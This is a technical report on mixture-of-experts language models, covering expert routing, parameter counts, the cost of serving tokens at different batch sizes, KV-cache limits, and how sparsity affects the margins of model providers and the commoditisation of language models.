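# Mixture-of-experts models: serving costs, profit margins and the commoditisation of language models

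## What a mixture-of-experts model is, and what a model's margin is

A mixture-of-experts model, or sparse model, is a language model whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers set by training, for every token, so storing more parameters means doing more arithmetic per token. A sparse model can store more parameters without a proportional increase in arithmetic. A company that sells access to a model pays for both the storage and the arithmetic, and its margin is the part of the price left after those payments.

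### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has two parts. Self-attention lets each token draw on other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*). A sparse model keeps self-attention but replaces the feed-forward network with a set of experts and a small network, the router, that picks among them.

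Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, is the simplest case to follow. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, set out the steps. A token arrives from attention as a list of 4,096 numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix and obtains eight scores, one for each expert in the layer. It keeps the two highest scores and converts them into mixing weights that add up to one. The two chosen experts, a and b, each process x, and the layer combines their outputs:

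y = w_a · E_a(x) + w_b · E_b(x)

If the top two scores were 2 and 1, the mixing weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. The other six experts do not run for this token, which saves computation. The combined output then goes to the next layer, which has its own router and eight experts. Mixtral has 32 layers, so each token is routed 32 times.

Newer models apply the same principle in more elaborate ways. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) studies how to run Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. According to the paper, Kimi K3's router scores 896 experts for each token and picks 16. The model reduces the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before passing them to the chosen experts, which keeps each expert small. Two shared experts also process every token, using all 7,168 numbers.

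### Experts are not subject specialists

In Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and the Kimi models, the router chooses experts for each token, and again in every layer, rather than once per query. A tax question therefore does not go to a tax expert, as the name "mixture of experts" might suggest. A designer could build a model that makes one routing decision per input, and *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that such a design typically groups experts by topic.

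Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts specialise by subject. They counted how often the model chose each expert in its first, middle and last layers for different kinds of text. The counts were very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and only marginally. Grammar and layout mattered more. The model always sent the indentation at the start of lines of computer code to the same experts, for example. Neighbouring tokens also shared an expert more often than chance would predict. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert about a quarter of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

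In the first three expert layers of DeepSeek-V4, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a fixed function of the token's identity number picks the experts (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The word "bank" therefore goes to the same experts in those layers whether it appears in a poem or a mortgage deed.

Experts do specialise, though, and sometimes in ways related to subject matter. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels individual experts: one responds to digits inside long identification numbers such as patent numbers, another to technical terms in computer science. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that flagged 560 experts in one small Kimi model as relevant to mathematics, 301 to medicine and 349 to satellite imagery. Retraining only the flagged experts gave an average accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 45.0% for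 the same number of experts picked at random. Some experts evidently matter more for medicine than others, but a medical question still uses a great many of them. If a router spread tokens evenly and independently over 256 experts, eight at a time, a passage of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in a layer. A provider therefore has to keep the whole model loaded, even for a customer who only asks about one subject.

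### Total and active parameters

Two numbers therefore describe the size of a sparse model. The total number of parameters it stores determines how much memory it needs, and the number of active parameters, those it uses for one token, determines how much arithmetic that token requires.

Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters, not the 56 billion (8 × 7 billion) its name suggests, because only the feed-forward part exists in eight versions. From the dimensions that Jiang and colleagues publish, one expert in one layer has 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 parameters, or about 176 million. Eight experts in each of 32 layers make 45.1 billion, and attention and the vocabulary tables add about 1.6 billion. A token uses two experts per layer, or 11.3 billion parameters in total, plus the same 1.6 billion, which gives the published figure of 13 billion active parameters.

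In larger models the two numbers are much further apart. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that a sparse layer of DeepSeek-V3 holds 0.19 billion parameters in attention and 11.3 billion in experts. Each token uses nine of these experts, which together hold 0.396 billion parameters, exactly as many as the feed-forward network in each of the model's first three layers, which are dense. The sparse layer thus stores nearly 29 times as many feed-forward parameters as a dense one for the same feed-forward work per token. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model takes up about 1.3 terabytes of memory, of which each token uses about 74 gigabytes.

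The table gives developers' published figures for five generations of sparse models. The DeepSeek-V3 figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the Kimi K2 figures come from *Kimi K2* (2025), by Moonshot's Kimi Team. Kimi K3's model card and the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), give the same figures.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer (E) | Routed experts per token (k) | Shared experts | Active fraction (s = k/E) |
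|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 | none | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 | 8 | 1 | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 | 1 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 | 1.8% |

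The active fraction counts only routed experts. Attention and the shared experts run for every token, so the active share of all parameters is somewhat higher. In DeepSeek-V3, 5.5% of all parameters are active for each token, compared with 3.1% of routed experts. A model with a low active fraction can still use many parameters per token. Kimi K3 uses a smaller fraction of its experts than Kimi K2 but has more than three times as many active parameters.

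In small-scale experiments, the Kimi Team found that adding experts while holding the active parameters fixed consistently lowered the model's prediction error. To reach the same error as a model with s = 1/48, a model with s = 1/8 needed 1.69 times as much training arithmetic, and one with s = 1/32 needed only 1.15 times as much. Extra experts also complicate the hardware set-up, so the team settled on s = 1/48 for Kimi K2 rather than adding more.

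### Where the design came from, and who uses it

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trace mixtures of experts back to 1991. They introduced a layer with up to thousands of experts and a router that activates only a few of them, and placed it between the layers of a recurrent network, the type of language model that preceded the transformer. Their largest models had 137 billion parameters. In one series of tests, a version with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than ordinary models that used roughly the same amount of computation. They also found that routers tend to favour a few experts, which then learn faster and attract still more tokens. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, blamed complexity, communication overhead and unstable training for the slow adoption of the idea. They moved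 the layer into a transformer, sent each token to a single expert, and scaled the design to a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 combines many small experts with a shared one. To stop the router from favouring a few experts, its training system slightly lowers the selection scores of overloaded experts after every step and raises those of idle ones.

All the models in the table are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Closed developers, which sell access but keep the parameters private, disclose much less. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model, from November 2025, as a sparse mixture-of-experts. According to Guruprakash and Krithika, whose comparison of these families runs to 2024, OpenAI has not published parameter counts for GPT-4 and its successors, and Anthropic has not published architectural details of its deployed models. People commonly infer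 that the GPT and Claude models are sparse from what competitors do and from the savings sparsity offers. They are probably right, but any serving cost derived from a supposed parameter count for these models rests on a guess. Developers also still make dense models. The page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists both dense and sparse designs within one open-weight family.

### What happens when a model answers

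Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the system reads the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and every new token requires another pass through all the layers. To avoid recomputing the earlier text at each pass, the system stores the "keys" and "values" that attention computes for each token. This store, called the KV cache, takes up GPU memory and normally grows with the length of the conversation.

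Sparse experts do not shrink the cache, which belongs to the attention part of the layer, so developers reduce it separately. DeepSeek reports that, for a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 10% of the cache that the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, although V4-Pro has more active parameters.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read stored parameters and cache from its memory. It often matters more in decode than arithmetic speed, because the chip must read many parameters to produce one token for each request. DeepSeek says that memory access, rather than computation, is the bottleneck for DeepSeek-V3's experts during decode. Providers therefore process many requests in a batch, so that they can use each read of the parameters to produce many tokens.

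### Cost, margin and commoditisation

A fixed cost, such as training, does not change with the number of tokens a company sells. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That sum leaves out earlier research and trial runs, which are also fixed costs. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, here a million tokens. It is close to zero on a GPU that would otherwise be idle, but a provider whose GPUs are full must rent more, so over a year the cost of serving rises with sales.

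Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue. Operating profit is what remains after the company has also paid for training, research, staff and marketing, so a company can have a healthy gross margin and still lose money.

A hypothetical developer sells 200 trillion tokens a year at $3 per million, which brings in $600 million of revenue. Serving those tokens costs $1.20 per million, or $240 million, so its gross profit is $360 million and its gross margin is 60%. Training, research and everything else cost $400 million, leaving an operating loss of $40 million for the year.

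Suppose another company, a host, downloads an open-weight model of the same quality and sells access to it at $1.50. The host has no training costs to recover. If customers see no difference between the two models, the developer has to match the price, and its gross margin drops to 20%. This is commoditisation, in which buyers come to treat rival models as interchangeable and the price falls towards cost. The table adds two cases in which a sparse design halves the cost of serving.

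| Case | Price per million tokens | Serving cost per million | Gross margin | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $3.00 | $1.20 | 60% | –$40 million |
| Equal open-weight model at $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.20 | 20% | –$340 million |
| Sparse design, no close rival | $3.00 | $0.60 | 80% | +$80 million |
| Sparse design, rivals have it too | $0.75 | $0.60 | 20% | –$370 million |

The same engineering gain produces both the best and the worst results in the table. The example unrealistically keeps sales at 200 trillion tokens, although lower prices usually increase use. But in the last case the developer earns only 15 cents of gross profit per million tokens, so it would have to sell more than thirteen times as many tokens to cover its fixed costs.

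Actual prices do not automatically follow this pattern. Moonshot priced K3 at $3 per million tokens of fresh input and $15 per million tokens of output when it announced the model (Kimi, 2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3 with DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model: both came close to the best models of their day, but Moonshot did not offer K3 as a cheap substitute. The comparison is limited because Moonshot set the price before it released K3's parameters, when no other host could yet undercut it.

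The rest of this report addresses two questions. The first is whether sparsity raises or lowers the margins of companies that sell language models, given that it also cuts their competitors' cost per token. The second is whether anything can stop prices from falling to cost, such as synthetic pretraining (the use of large amounts of model-generated text from the early stages of training) or some other method that a developer can keep to itself.

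## What it costs to produce a token with a sparse model

A sparse design cuts the arithmetic for every token, but its effect on memory reading is less dependable. A single request uses only a few experts per layer, while a batch of requests from different users soon uses nearly all of them, and providers need large batches to run their GPUs profitably. The saving therefore depends on how many requests a provider handles at once and how long they are.

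### From parameters to dollars

For each token, the model multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. These two operations per parameter come to about 2 × N_active operations per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so it needs about 74 billion operations per token. A dense model with the same 671 billion total parameters would need 18 times as many.

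The GPUs must also read the parameters from memory, and here the batch matters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, assumes that the router picks experts uniformly and independently. One token then misses a given expert with probability 1 − s, where s is the active fraction, and all B tokens in the batch miss it with probability (1 − s)^B. The batch therefore touches an expected share of 1 − (1 − s)^B of the experts, and

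parameters read per step = N_always + [1 − (1 − s)^B] × N_routed

N_always is the number of parameters that every token uses, including those in attention and the shared experts. In DeepSeek-V3 it is about 17 billion, based on the layer sizes given earlier, and the routed experts hold the other 654 billion.

A GPU can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. GPUs also exchange data with one another, and some of that time they cannot hide behind other work:

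step time = max(arithmetic ÷ C, bytes read ÷ M) + exposed communication time

C is the number of operations per second that all the GPUs can perform together, and M is their combined memory bandwidth. Each decoding step produces one token for every request in the batch, which gives the cost:

cost per token = GPU cost per hour ÷ tokens per hour = (GPU cost per second × step time) ÷ B

The table below applies these formulas to DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per parameter, on Nvidia's H100. It uses the specifications and rental price in Erdil: 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, 3.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and $2 an hour. The speeds are peak values, and the calculation leaves out communication and the KV cache, so the costs are lower bounds. The number of GPUs doesn't affect the cost per token, because doubling it halves the step time and doubles the hourly bill.

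| Batch (B) | Share of routed experts touched | Average tokens per expert | Parameters read per step | Minimum cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.03 | 37 billion | $6.30 |
| 8 | 22% | 0.25 | 164 billion | $3.44 |
| 32 | 64% | 1 | 434 billion | $2.28 |
| 128 | 98% | 4 | 660 billion | $0.87 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 32 | 671 billion | $0.11 |
| 9,600 | 100% | 300 | 671 billion | $0.02 |

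Going from one request to eight cuts the sparse model's cost per token by less than half, because the seven extra requests use about 49 more experts in every layer and the GPUs have to read them all. In a dense model, the cost per token would fall by a factor of eight, because all eight requests use the same parameters. Beyond a batch of about 128, hardly any experts are left to add, so from 128 to 1,024 requests the sparse model's cost per token falls almost in inverse proportion to the batch size, as it would in a dense model.

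Measurements support the main assumption that reading experts from memory takes up most of the time. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, ran Qwen3-30B, a small sparse model from Alibaba, on one H100 and timed each expert layer. The time rose linearly with the number of different experts in use, and a linear fit explained more than 99% of the variation. When they changed the routing to reduce the average number of experts from 48.8 to 25.1, the layer time fell from 175.7 to 106.8 microseconds, or 2.9 microseconds for each expert removed. That is about how long an H100 at its rated bandwidth takes to read one of these experts, which occupies 9.4 megabytes. The arithmetic inside the experts therefore adds almost no time at these batch sizes.

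### The critical batch size

A larger batch stops lowering the cost per token once arithmetic takes as long as reading. For a dense model with p bytes per parameter, Erdil gives the critical batch as

B* = p × C ÷ (2 × M)

With the H100 figures above, this is 2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 3.3 × 10¹²), or about 300. The chip could use a parameter for about 300 tokens in the time it takes to read it. A dense model reaches this point with about 300 requests, since each uses every parameter.

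In a sparse model, the average expert receives only s × B tokens, so the batch has to be 1/s times larger. DeepSeek-V3 activates 8 of its 256 experts, or 1 in 32, so it needs a batch of 300 × 32 = 9,600 requests. At a batch of 128, an expert handles an average of four tokens each time the GPU reads its weights, little more than 1% of the 300 it could handle in the same time.

Estimates of this threshold vary, partly because people define it differently. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, multiplies 300 by the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3 that gives about 5,400. This is lower than 9,600 because it balances reading and arithmetic over the whole model, including attention and the shared experts, which need a batch of only about 300. Between 5,400 and 9,600 requests, memory reads still limit the routed experts but not the rest of the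 model. Pope's own figure for DeepSeek is 2,400 because he assumes that 32 experts are active rather than eight. Oncescu and colleagues put the threshold for Qwen3, which uses 8 of 128 experts, at about 1,600. They assume that a GPU needs only 100 to 200 tokens per expert. The H100 figure of 300 would give 4,800.

Newer hardware has not removed the need for large batches. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, arithmetic speed and bandwidth have both risen greatly over three generations of Nvidia chips, but the ratio between them has stayed fairly stable. Models have also become sparser, so they need larger batches. At 300 tokens per expert, Mixtral needed a batch of 1,200 tokens, while Kimi K3 needs 16,800 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 19,200.

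A provider that falls short of these numbers can still get most of the savings. In the table, going from 128 to 1,024 requests saves 76 cents per million tokens, and going on to 9,600 saves only another nine. Very small batches make a sparse model expensive. According to Epoch AI, a sparse model costs less to run than a dense model with the same total parameters, but more than a dense model with the same active parameters. This doesn't settle how it compares with a dense model of equal quality.

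### Why reading a prompt is cheaper than writing an answer

In prefill, a single long prompt acts as a large batch. A prompt of 9,600 tokens gives each expert in DeepSeek-V3 about 300 tokens on average, and a few shorter prompts together can do the same. The cost then depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic, so the provider gets nearly the full 18-fold saving over a dense model with 671 billion parameters. In decode, each request contributes one token per step. At a batch of 128, the GPUs read 98% of what they would read from memory for that dense model, so there is almost no saving on memory reads.

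Dense models also use GPUs less efficiently in decode than in prefill. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, uses about 17% of the available arithmetic speed in decode at a practical serving speed, and expects 50% or more in prefill. Input tokens should then cost about a third as much as output tokens, which matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o. Moonshot charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens on Kimi K3. Pope takes a gap of that size as a sign that reading from memory limits decode speed. But prices also depend on what customers will pay, so they are weak evidence about any one model's costs.

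### The KV cache limits the batch

The critical batch of 9,600 does not account for the KV cache. Each request needs its own cache, which has to fit in the memory left over after the parameters are loaded. *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026) describes a "double penalty" on sparse models in decode. Routing divides the batch among many experts, so each read serves fewer tokens, and the stored experts take up memory that could have held the caches of more requests.

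Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. DeepSeek-V3's parameters fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which leaves 609 for everything else. The number of requests that fit in the remaining space depends on the design of the attention mechanism.

Standard attention has many "heads", parallel units that each store their own key and value for every token. If DeepSeek-V3 stored these in full for its 128 heads, the cache would take about 4 megabytes per token. Many models shrink the cache with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Erdil puts the cache of Mistral Large 2, a dense model that uses it, at about 360 kilobytes per token. DeepSeek uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector per layer instead of separate keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 keeps 512 numbers for content and 64 for position in each of its 61 layers.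 At two bytes per number, this comes to about 70 kilobytes per token.

The next table shows how many requests would fit into the 609 gigabytes with each type of cache.

| Cache design | Cache per token | Requests of 4,096 tokens | Requests of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full keys and values | 4 MB | 37 | 1 |
| Grouped-query attention, as in Mistral Large 2 | 360 KB | 413 | 16 |
| MLA, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | about 2,100 | 86 |

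These are upper limits, because they leave no room for working memory or for parameters that several GPUs must duplicate. Without MLA's compression, DeepSeek-V3 would fall in the expensive rows of the first table even with fairly short requests. With it, the model can handle well over 1,000 requests at 4,096 tokens, but fewer than 100 when conversations are very long.

Adding GPUs allows larger batches, but memory still limits their size. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) modelled DeepSeek-V3 on clusters of H100s in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, and their estimates were within 10% of real running times. They count about 1 gigabyte of cache for a request of 8,192 tokens, compared with the roughly 0.6 gigabytes implied by 70 kilobytes per token. By their count, 64 such requests nearly fill an H100 that also holds its share of DeepSeek-V3. A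 cluster of 64 GPUs could therefore hold about 4,100 requests, less than half the critical batch.

The cache also takes time to read. Larger batches spread the cost of reading parameters over more tokens, but not the cost of reading the cache, because each user has a different conversation. For a 4,096-token request to DeepSeek-V3, reading the cache costs at least five cents per million output tokens at any batch size, more than twice the two cents for arithmetic in the first table. At 100,000 tokens, it costs about $1.18 per million output tokens. Erdil calculates $6.06 for Mistral Large 2 at that length, and finds that reading its cache costs more than reading its parameters once the batch size exceeds seven.

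MLA's compressed vectors are longer than the keys they replace, so attention in DeepSeek-V3 takes about four times as much arithmetic as in a standard design. According to Erdil, this arithmetic can become the bottleneck for MLA models at around ten thousand tokens.

### Speed for each user against total output

A provider can choose a smaller batch to give each user a faster answer. The following table shows the effect for DeepSeek-V3 on 16 H100s that cost $32 an hour in total, with 4,096 tokens of cache per request. The figures still leave out communication between the GPUs.

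| Batch | Step time | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Minimum cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1 ms | 318 | 2,500 | $3.49 |
| 32 | 8.4 ms | 119 | 3,800 | $2.33 |
| 128 | 13.2 ms | 76 | 9,700 | $0.92 |
| 512 | 15.5 ms | 65 | 33,000 | $0.27 |
| 2,048 | 23.9 ms | 42 | 86,000 | $0.10 |

Going from 128 to 2,048 requests cuts each user's speed by a little under half and raises the provider's output nearly ninefold. In the last row, parameters and caches fill almost all the memory, and the step takes about as long as reading the entire memory once. Pope uses this reading time as a rule of thumb for the length of a decoding step, and puts it at 15 to 20 milliseconds on many generations of hardware.

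Some coding services offer "fast modes", which the host of the interview with Pope says stream tokens at 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. A "slow mode" would be harder to sell, because once a provider has spread the parameter reading over a large batch, each request still needs its own arithmetic and cache reading, and longer waits reduce neither.

The top rows of the table are too optimistic because they leave out communication, which takes up much of each step at small batches. Erdil's model includes it and gives a maximum of 215 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, regardless of cost. In the same analysis, a cheaper set-up with 54 GPUs and a batch of 247 produces 116 tokens per second per user at $1.10 per million tokens. Reading the parameters alone would cost about $0.46 per million tokens at that batch size. The choice of 116 tokens per second assumes that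 the value of a token to buyers rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Under that assumption, Erdil's model fits the prices and speeds found on the market.

Providers can hide some of the communication time by splitting a batch in two and computing one half while the other half's data is in transit. Choi and colleagues find that this works only with large batches. Two small half-batches each need most of the same experts, so the GPUs read the parameters twice and can lose more time than they save. Customers who accept slower output are therefore cheaper to serve, both because they allow larger batches and because larger batches let providers hide the communication time. The paper's scenarios allow 15 milliseconds per token for a reasoning model, 40 for a chatbot and 100 for generating synthetic data.

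Both of Erdil's speeds for DeepSeek-V3 assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The check requires hardly any extra reading for a dense model, but for a sparse model each drafted token may require reading additional experts. *XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight requests, each with three drafted tokens plus the usual one, which makes a batch of 32 tokens. In DeepSeek-V3, that raises the expected share of experts used from 22% to 64%. The actual increase is smaller because neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts. *The Limits of Speculation* (2026) measured single requests to a sparse model. A pass over two tokens used 12.1 different experts per layer and took 9.0 milliseconds, while a pass over ten used 29.0 and took 13.4 milliseconds. If the large model accepts most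 of the drafts, the longer pass still takes less time per token.

The dollar figures would be lower on current chips. SemiAnalysis' *Mixture of experts* compares Nvidia's newer B200, using four-bit parameters, with the H100, using eight-bit ones, on the sparse model MiniMax-M2.5. The B200 produced 4.0 times as much output per dollar as the H100 at 22 tokens per second per user, and 8.2 times as much at 110.

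### When routing is not uniform

Real routers choose some experts more often than others, and tokens from similar texts tend to go to the same experts. Both tendencies reduce the number of different experts a batch uses, so the uniform formula usually overstates how much the GPUs have to read. For a batch of 16 on Qwen3-30B, the formula predicts 82 of the 128 experts, but Oncescu and colleagues measured an average of 48.8, about 40% fewer. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because 16 was the maximum batch size and the batch shrank whenever requests finished. To explain the whole gap, the batch would have had to stay at seven or eight throughout. The requests in each test also came from a single benchmark, which makes them more alike than the traffic of a public service.

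DeepSeek's models seem to follow the formula more closely. Vankov and colleagues report that its predictions for DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, closely match what they observed: 57 experts at a batch of 8 and 163 at a batch of 32. For a batch of 64, they report 95% of experts, where the formula predicts 87%. Uneven routing cannot explain this gap, because it would reduce the number of experts used. The error hardly matters for large batches, which use nearly every expert regardless of how the router assigns tokens.

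Uneven routing causes a different problem in large batches. The formula for the critical batch uses the average load per expert, but popular experts reach 300 tokens well before the batch reaches 9,600, and rarely chosen ones reach it later or not at all. If the experts sit on different GPUs, all the GPUs must wait for the busiest one before the next layer can start. Assuming uniform routing therefore overestimates how many weights are read in small batches, and underestimates the waiting time when a provider spreads a model over many GPUs.

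Providers can also change the routing to save money. *BASE* (2026) notes that decode time depends mainly on how many experts the GPUs fetch for the batch, so several recent methods steer tokens towards experts that other tokens already need. Oncescu and colleagues let each token keep its few highest-scoring experts and choose the rest from those already in use. At batches of up to 16, this cut the time spent in expert layers by 39% on Qwen3-30B and by 15% on the larger Qwen3-235B, with little or no loss of accuracy on most tests. XShare chooses experts for the whole batch and uses up to 30% fewer of them, and a version for experts on separate GPUs reduced the load on the busiest GPU from 25.6 experts to 8.6. With such methods, a token's output can depend slightly on which other requests are in the batch, and two hosts can serve the same open-weight model at different costs and with slightly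 different answers.

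## Whether a sparse model is cheaper to serve than a dense model of equal quality

A sparse model is cheaper to serve than a dense model of equal quality when it processes prompts or decodes thousands of short requests at once. With batches of roughly ten to a thousand requests, the dense model can be cheaper because the GPUs read fewer parameters. The width of this middle range depends on the quality-equivalence factor, q, which is the number of parameters in a dense model divided by the number of active parameters in a sparse model of equal quality. Researchers have measured q mainly in small models.

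### Three comparisons

People who call sparse models cheap or expensive are often comparing them with different dense models. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with three dense models. It assumes a batch large enough to use nearly all the experts, and the last row also assumes q = 4.

| Dense model with the same | Size of the dense model | Its arithmetic per token, relative to DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3's parameter reads per step, relative to the dense model |
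|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 18 times | the same |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | the same | 18 times |
| Quality, if q = 4 | 148 billion | 4 times | 4.5 times |

DeepSeek-V3 looks efficient in the first row and wasteful in the second. The third row, which compares it with a dense model of equal quality, is the one a provider needs when deciding what to serve, because customers pay for the quality of the answers. In that comparison, DeepSeek-V3 does a quarter of the arithmetic, but the GPUs must read 4.5 times as many parameters.

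### The same total size

Epoch AI estimates that decoding short contexts at high speed costs about the same with a model that uses one in eight of its experts per token as with a dense model that has half as many total parameters. Its example is GPT-4, which it assumes has 1.8 trillion parameters, 275 billion of them active, and uses 2 of 16 experts per token.

For each resource that limits fast decoding, the estimate asks how large a dense model would have to be to use as much of it:

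- Memory reads match those of a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters, because a batch uses nearly all the experts.
- The number of layers that a token passes through in sequence matches a dense model with about 400 billion. GPT-4 supposedly has 120 layers, and Llama 3 405B has 126.
- Data traffic between GPUs matches a dense model with about 635 billion. A dense model of GPT-4's size and depth would be four times as wide. GPT-4 sends each token to two experts, so it needs half the traffic, as much as a dense model about 35% as large.

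Arithmetic drops out, because fast decoding requires small batches. Epoch AI then takes a geometric mean, giving memory reads a weight of one half and the other two a quarter each:

1,800^0.5 × 400^0.25 × 635^0.25 ≈ 950 billion parameters

The weights are based on a guess that memory and the network take up about equal time. By this estimate, a model that uses one in four experts costs as much to serve as a dense model 65% of its total size. In prefill, or in slow decoding with large batches, GPT-4 would instead cost as much as a dense model with 275 billion parameters.

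If GPT-4 decodes like a 950-billion-parameter dense model while using 275 billion parameters per token, it is cheaper to serve than an equally good dense model only if q is above 3.5. Epoch AI's general formula for the equivalent dense size divides total parameters by E^0.44 ÷ k^0.63. This gives about 217 billion for DeepSeek-V3, and so a break-even q of 5.9. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is less certain, because the formula comes from models with a few large experts rather than hundreds of small ones.

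### The same arithmetic

Pratyush Patel and three co-authors presented *Demystifying the Mixture of Experts Serving Tax* at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys in May 2026. The sparse models they tested performed two to three times worse than dense models that do the same amount of arithmetic per token. The size of this "tax" varies with the model, how the provider divides it among GPUs, and the phase of inference. For example, uneven routing slows prefill but can speed up decode.

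Part of the slowdown from using more experts remains even when every expert has the same amount of work. In *The Cost of Expertise*, Abuzakuk, Balmau and colleagues (2026) timed a single expert layer on Nvidia's A100, with tokens spread evenly over the experts in use. With batches of 8 to 128 tokens, the layer took longer the more experts it used, which they attribute to memory reads rather than arithmetic.

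A sparse model can be cheaper to serve than a dense model of equal quality even if it costs two to three times as much as a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Suppose a dense model with 10 billion parameters costs $1 per million tokens to serve, and a sparse model with 10 billion active parameters costs $2.50. If q = 4, the dense model of equal quality has 40 billion parameters and costs about $4, assuming a dense model's cost grows in proportion to its size, so the sparse model is 38% cheaper. If q = 2.5, they cost the same.

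A provider also cannot assume that one model's tax applies to another. Under the cost formulas in the previous section, DeepSeek-V3 would have a tax of two to three only at batches of about 1,800 to 2,700 requests. At a batch of 128, its tax would be almost 18.

### The qs inequality

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, of the chip maker AMD, compare models of equal quality directly. Their argument concerns decoding when memory reads are the bottleneck and the batch is large enough to use every expert.

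Let W be the size of the experts that one token uses. All the experts together are 1/s times as large, so the GPUs read W/s in each step and spread it over B tokens:

sparse model: expert bytes per token = W ÷ (s × B)

A dense model of equal quality has a feed-forward network q times as large as W, and every token in the batch uses all of it:

dense model: feed-forward bytes per token = q × W ÷ B

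Dividing the first line by the second gives 1/(qs), so the sparse model moves more bytes per token than the dense one if qs is below 1. With q = 5 and DeepSeek-V3's active fraction of 1/32, qs is 0.156, and the sparse model moves 6.4 times as many bytes per token.

The batch size cancels out, leaving qs as the size of the equal-quality dense network divided by the total size of the experts. So the inequality means that when GPUs spend their time reading parameters, the model with fewer parameters to read is cheaper to serve. All five older sparse models the paper lists have a qs between 0.0015 and 0.19.

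### The 4.5-fold advantage for a dense model

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena also modelled complete decoding steps, including attention and communication. They estimate from this model, rather than from measurements, that with 128,000 tokens of context a dense model of equal quality would produce 4.5 times as many tokens per second as DeepSeek-V3. The estimate assumes 64 GPUs, each with 180 gigabytes of memory, 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. Each parameter takes one byte and each cache entry two, and q is 5. The batch is the largest that fits in memory, which is 244 requests for DeepSeek-V3 and 267 for the dense model.

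The dense model's advantage varies with the length of the context:

| Context | Requests, DeepSeek-V3 | Requests, dense model | Dense advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 31,349 | 34,263 | 2.1 times |
| 16,000 | 1,959 | 2,141 | 5.3 times |
| 128,000 | 244 | 267 | 4.5 times |
| 4 million | 7 | 8 | 1.3 times |
| 16 million | 1 | 1 | none |

At 1,000 tokens, parameter reads have little effect on the comparison. DeepSeek-V3 needs a tenth of the dense model's arithmetic time, but it spends 17 times its own arithmetic time on communication that, in the cost model, cannot overlap with other work. Such overlap is easiest to achieve with large batches, so a well-tuned system might do much better in this row.

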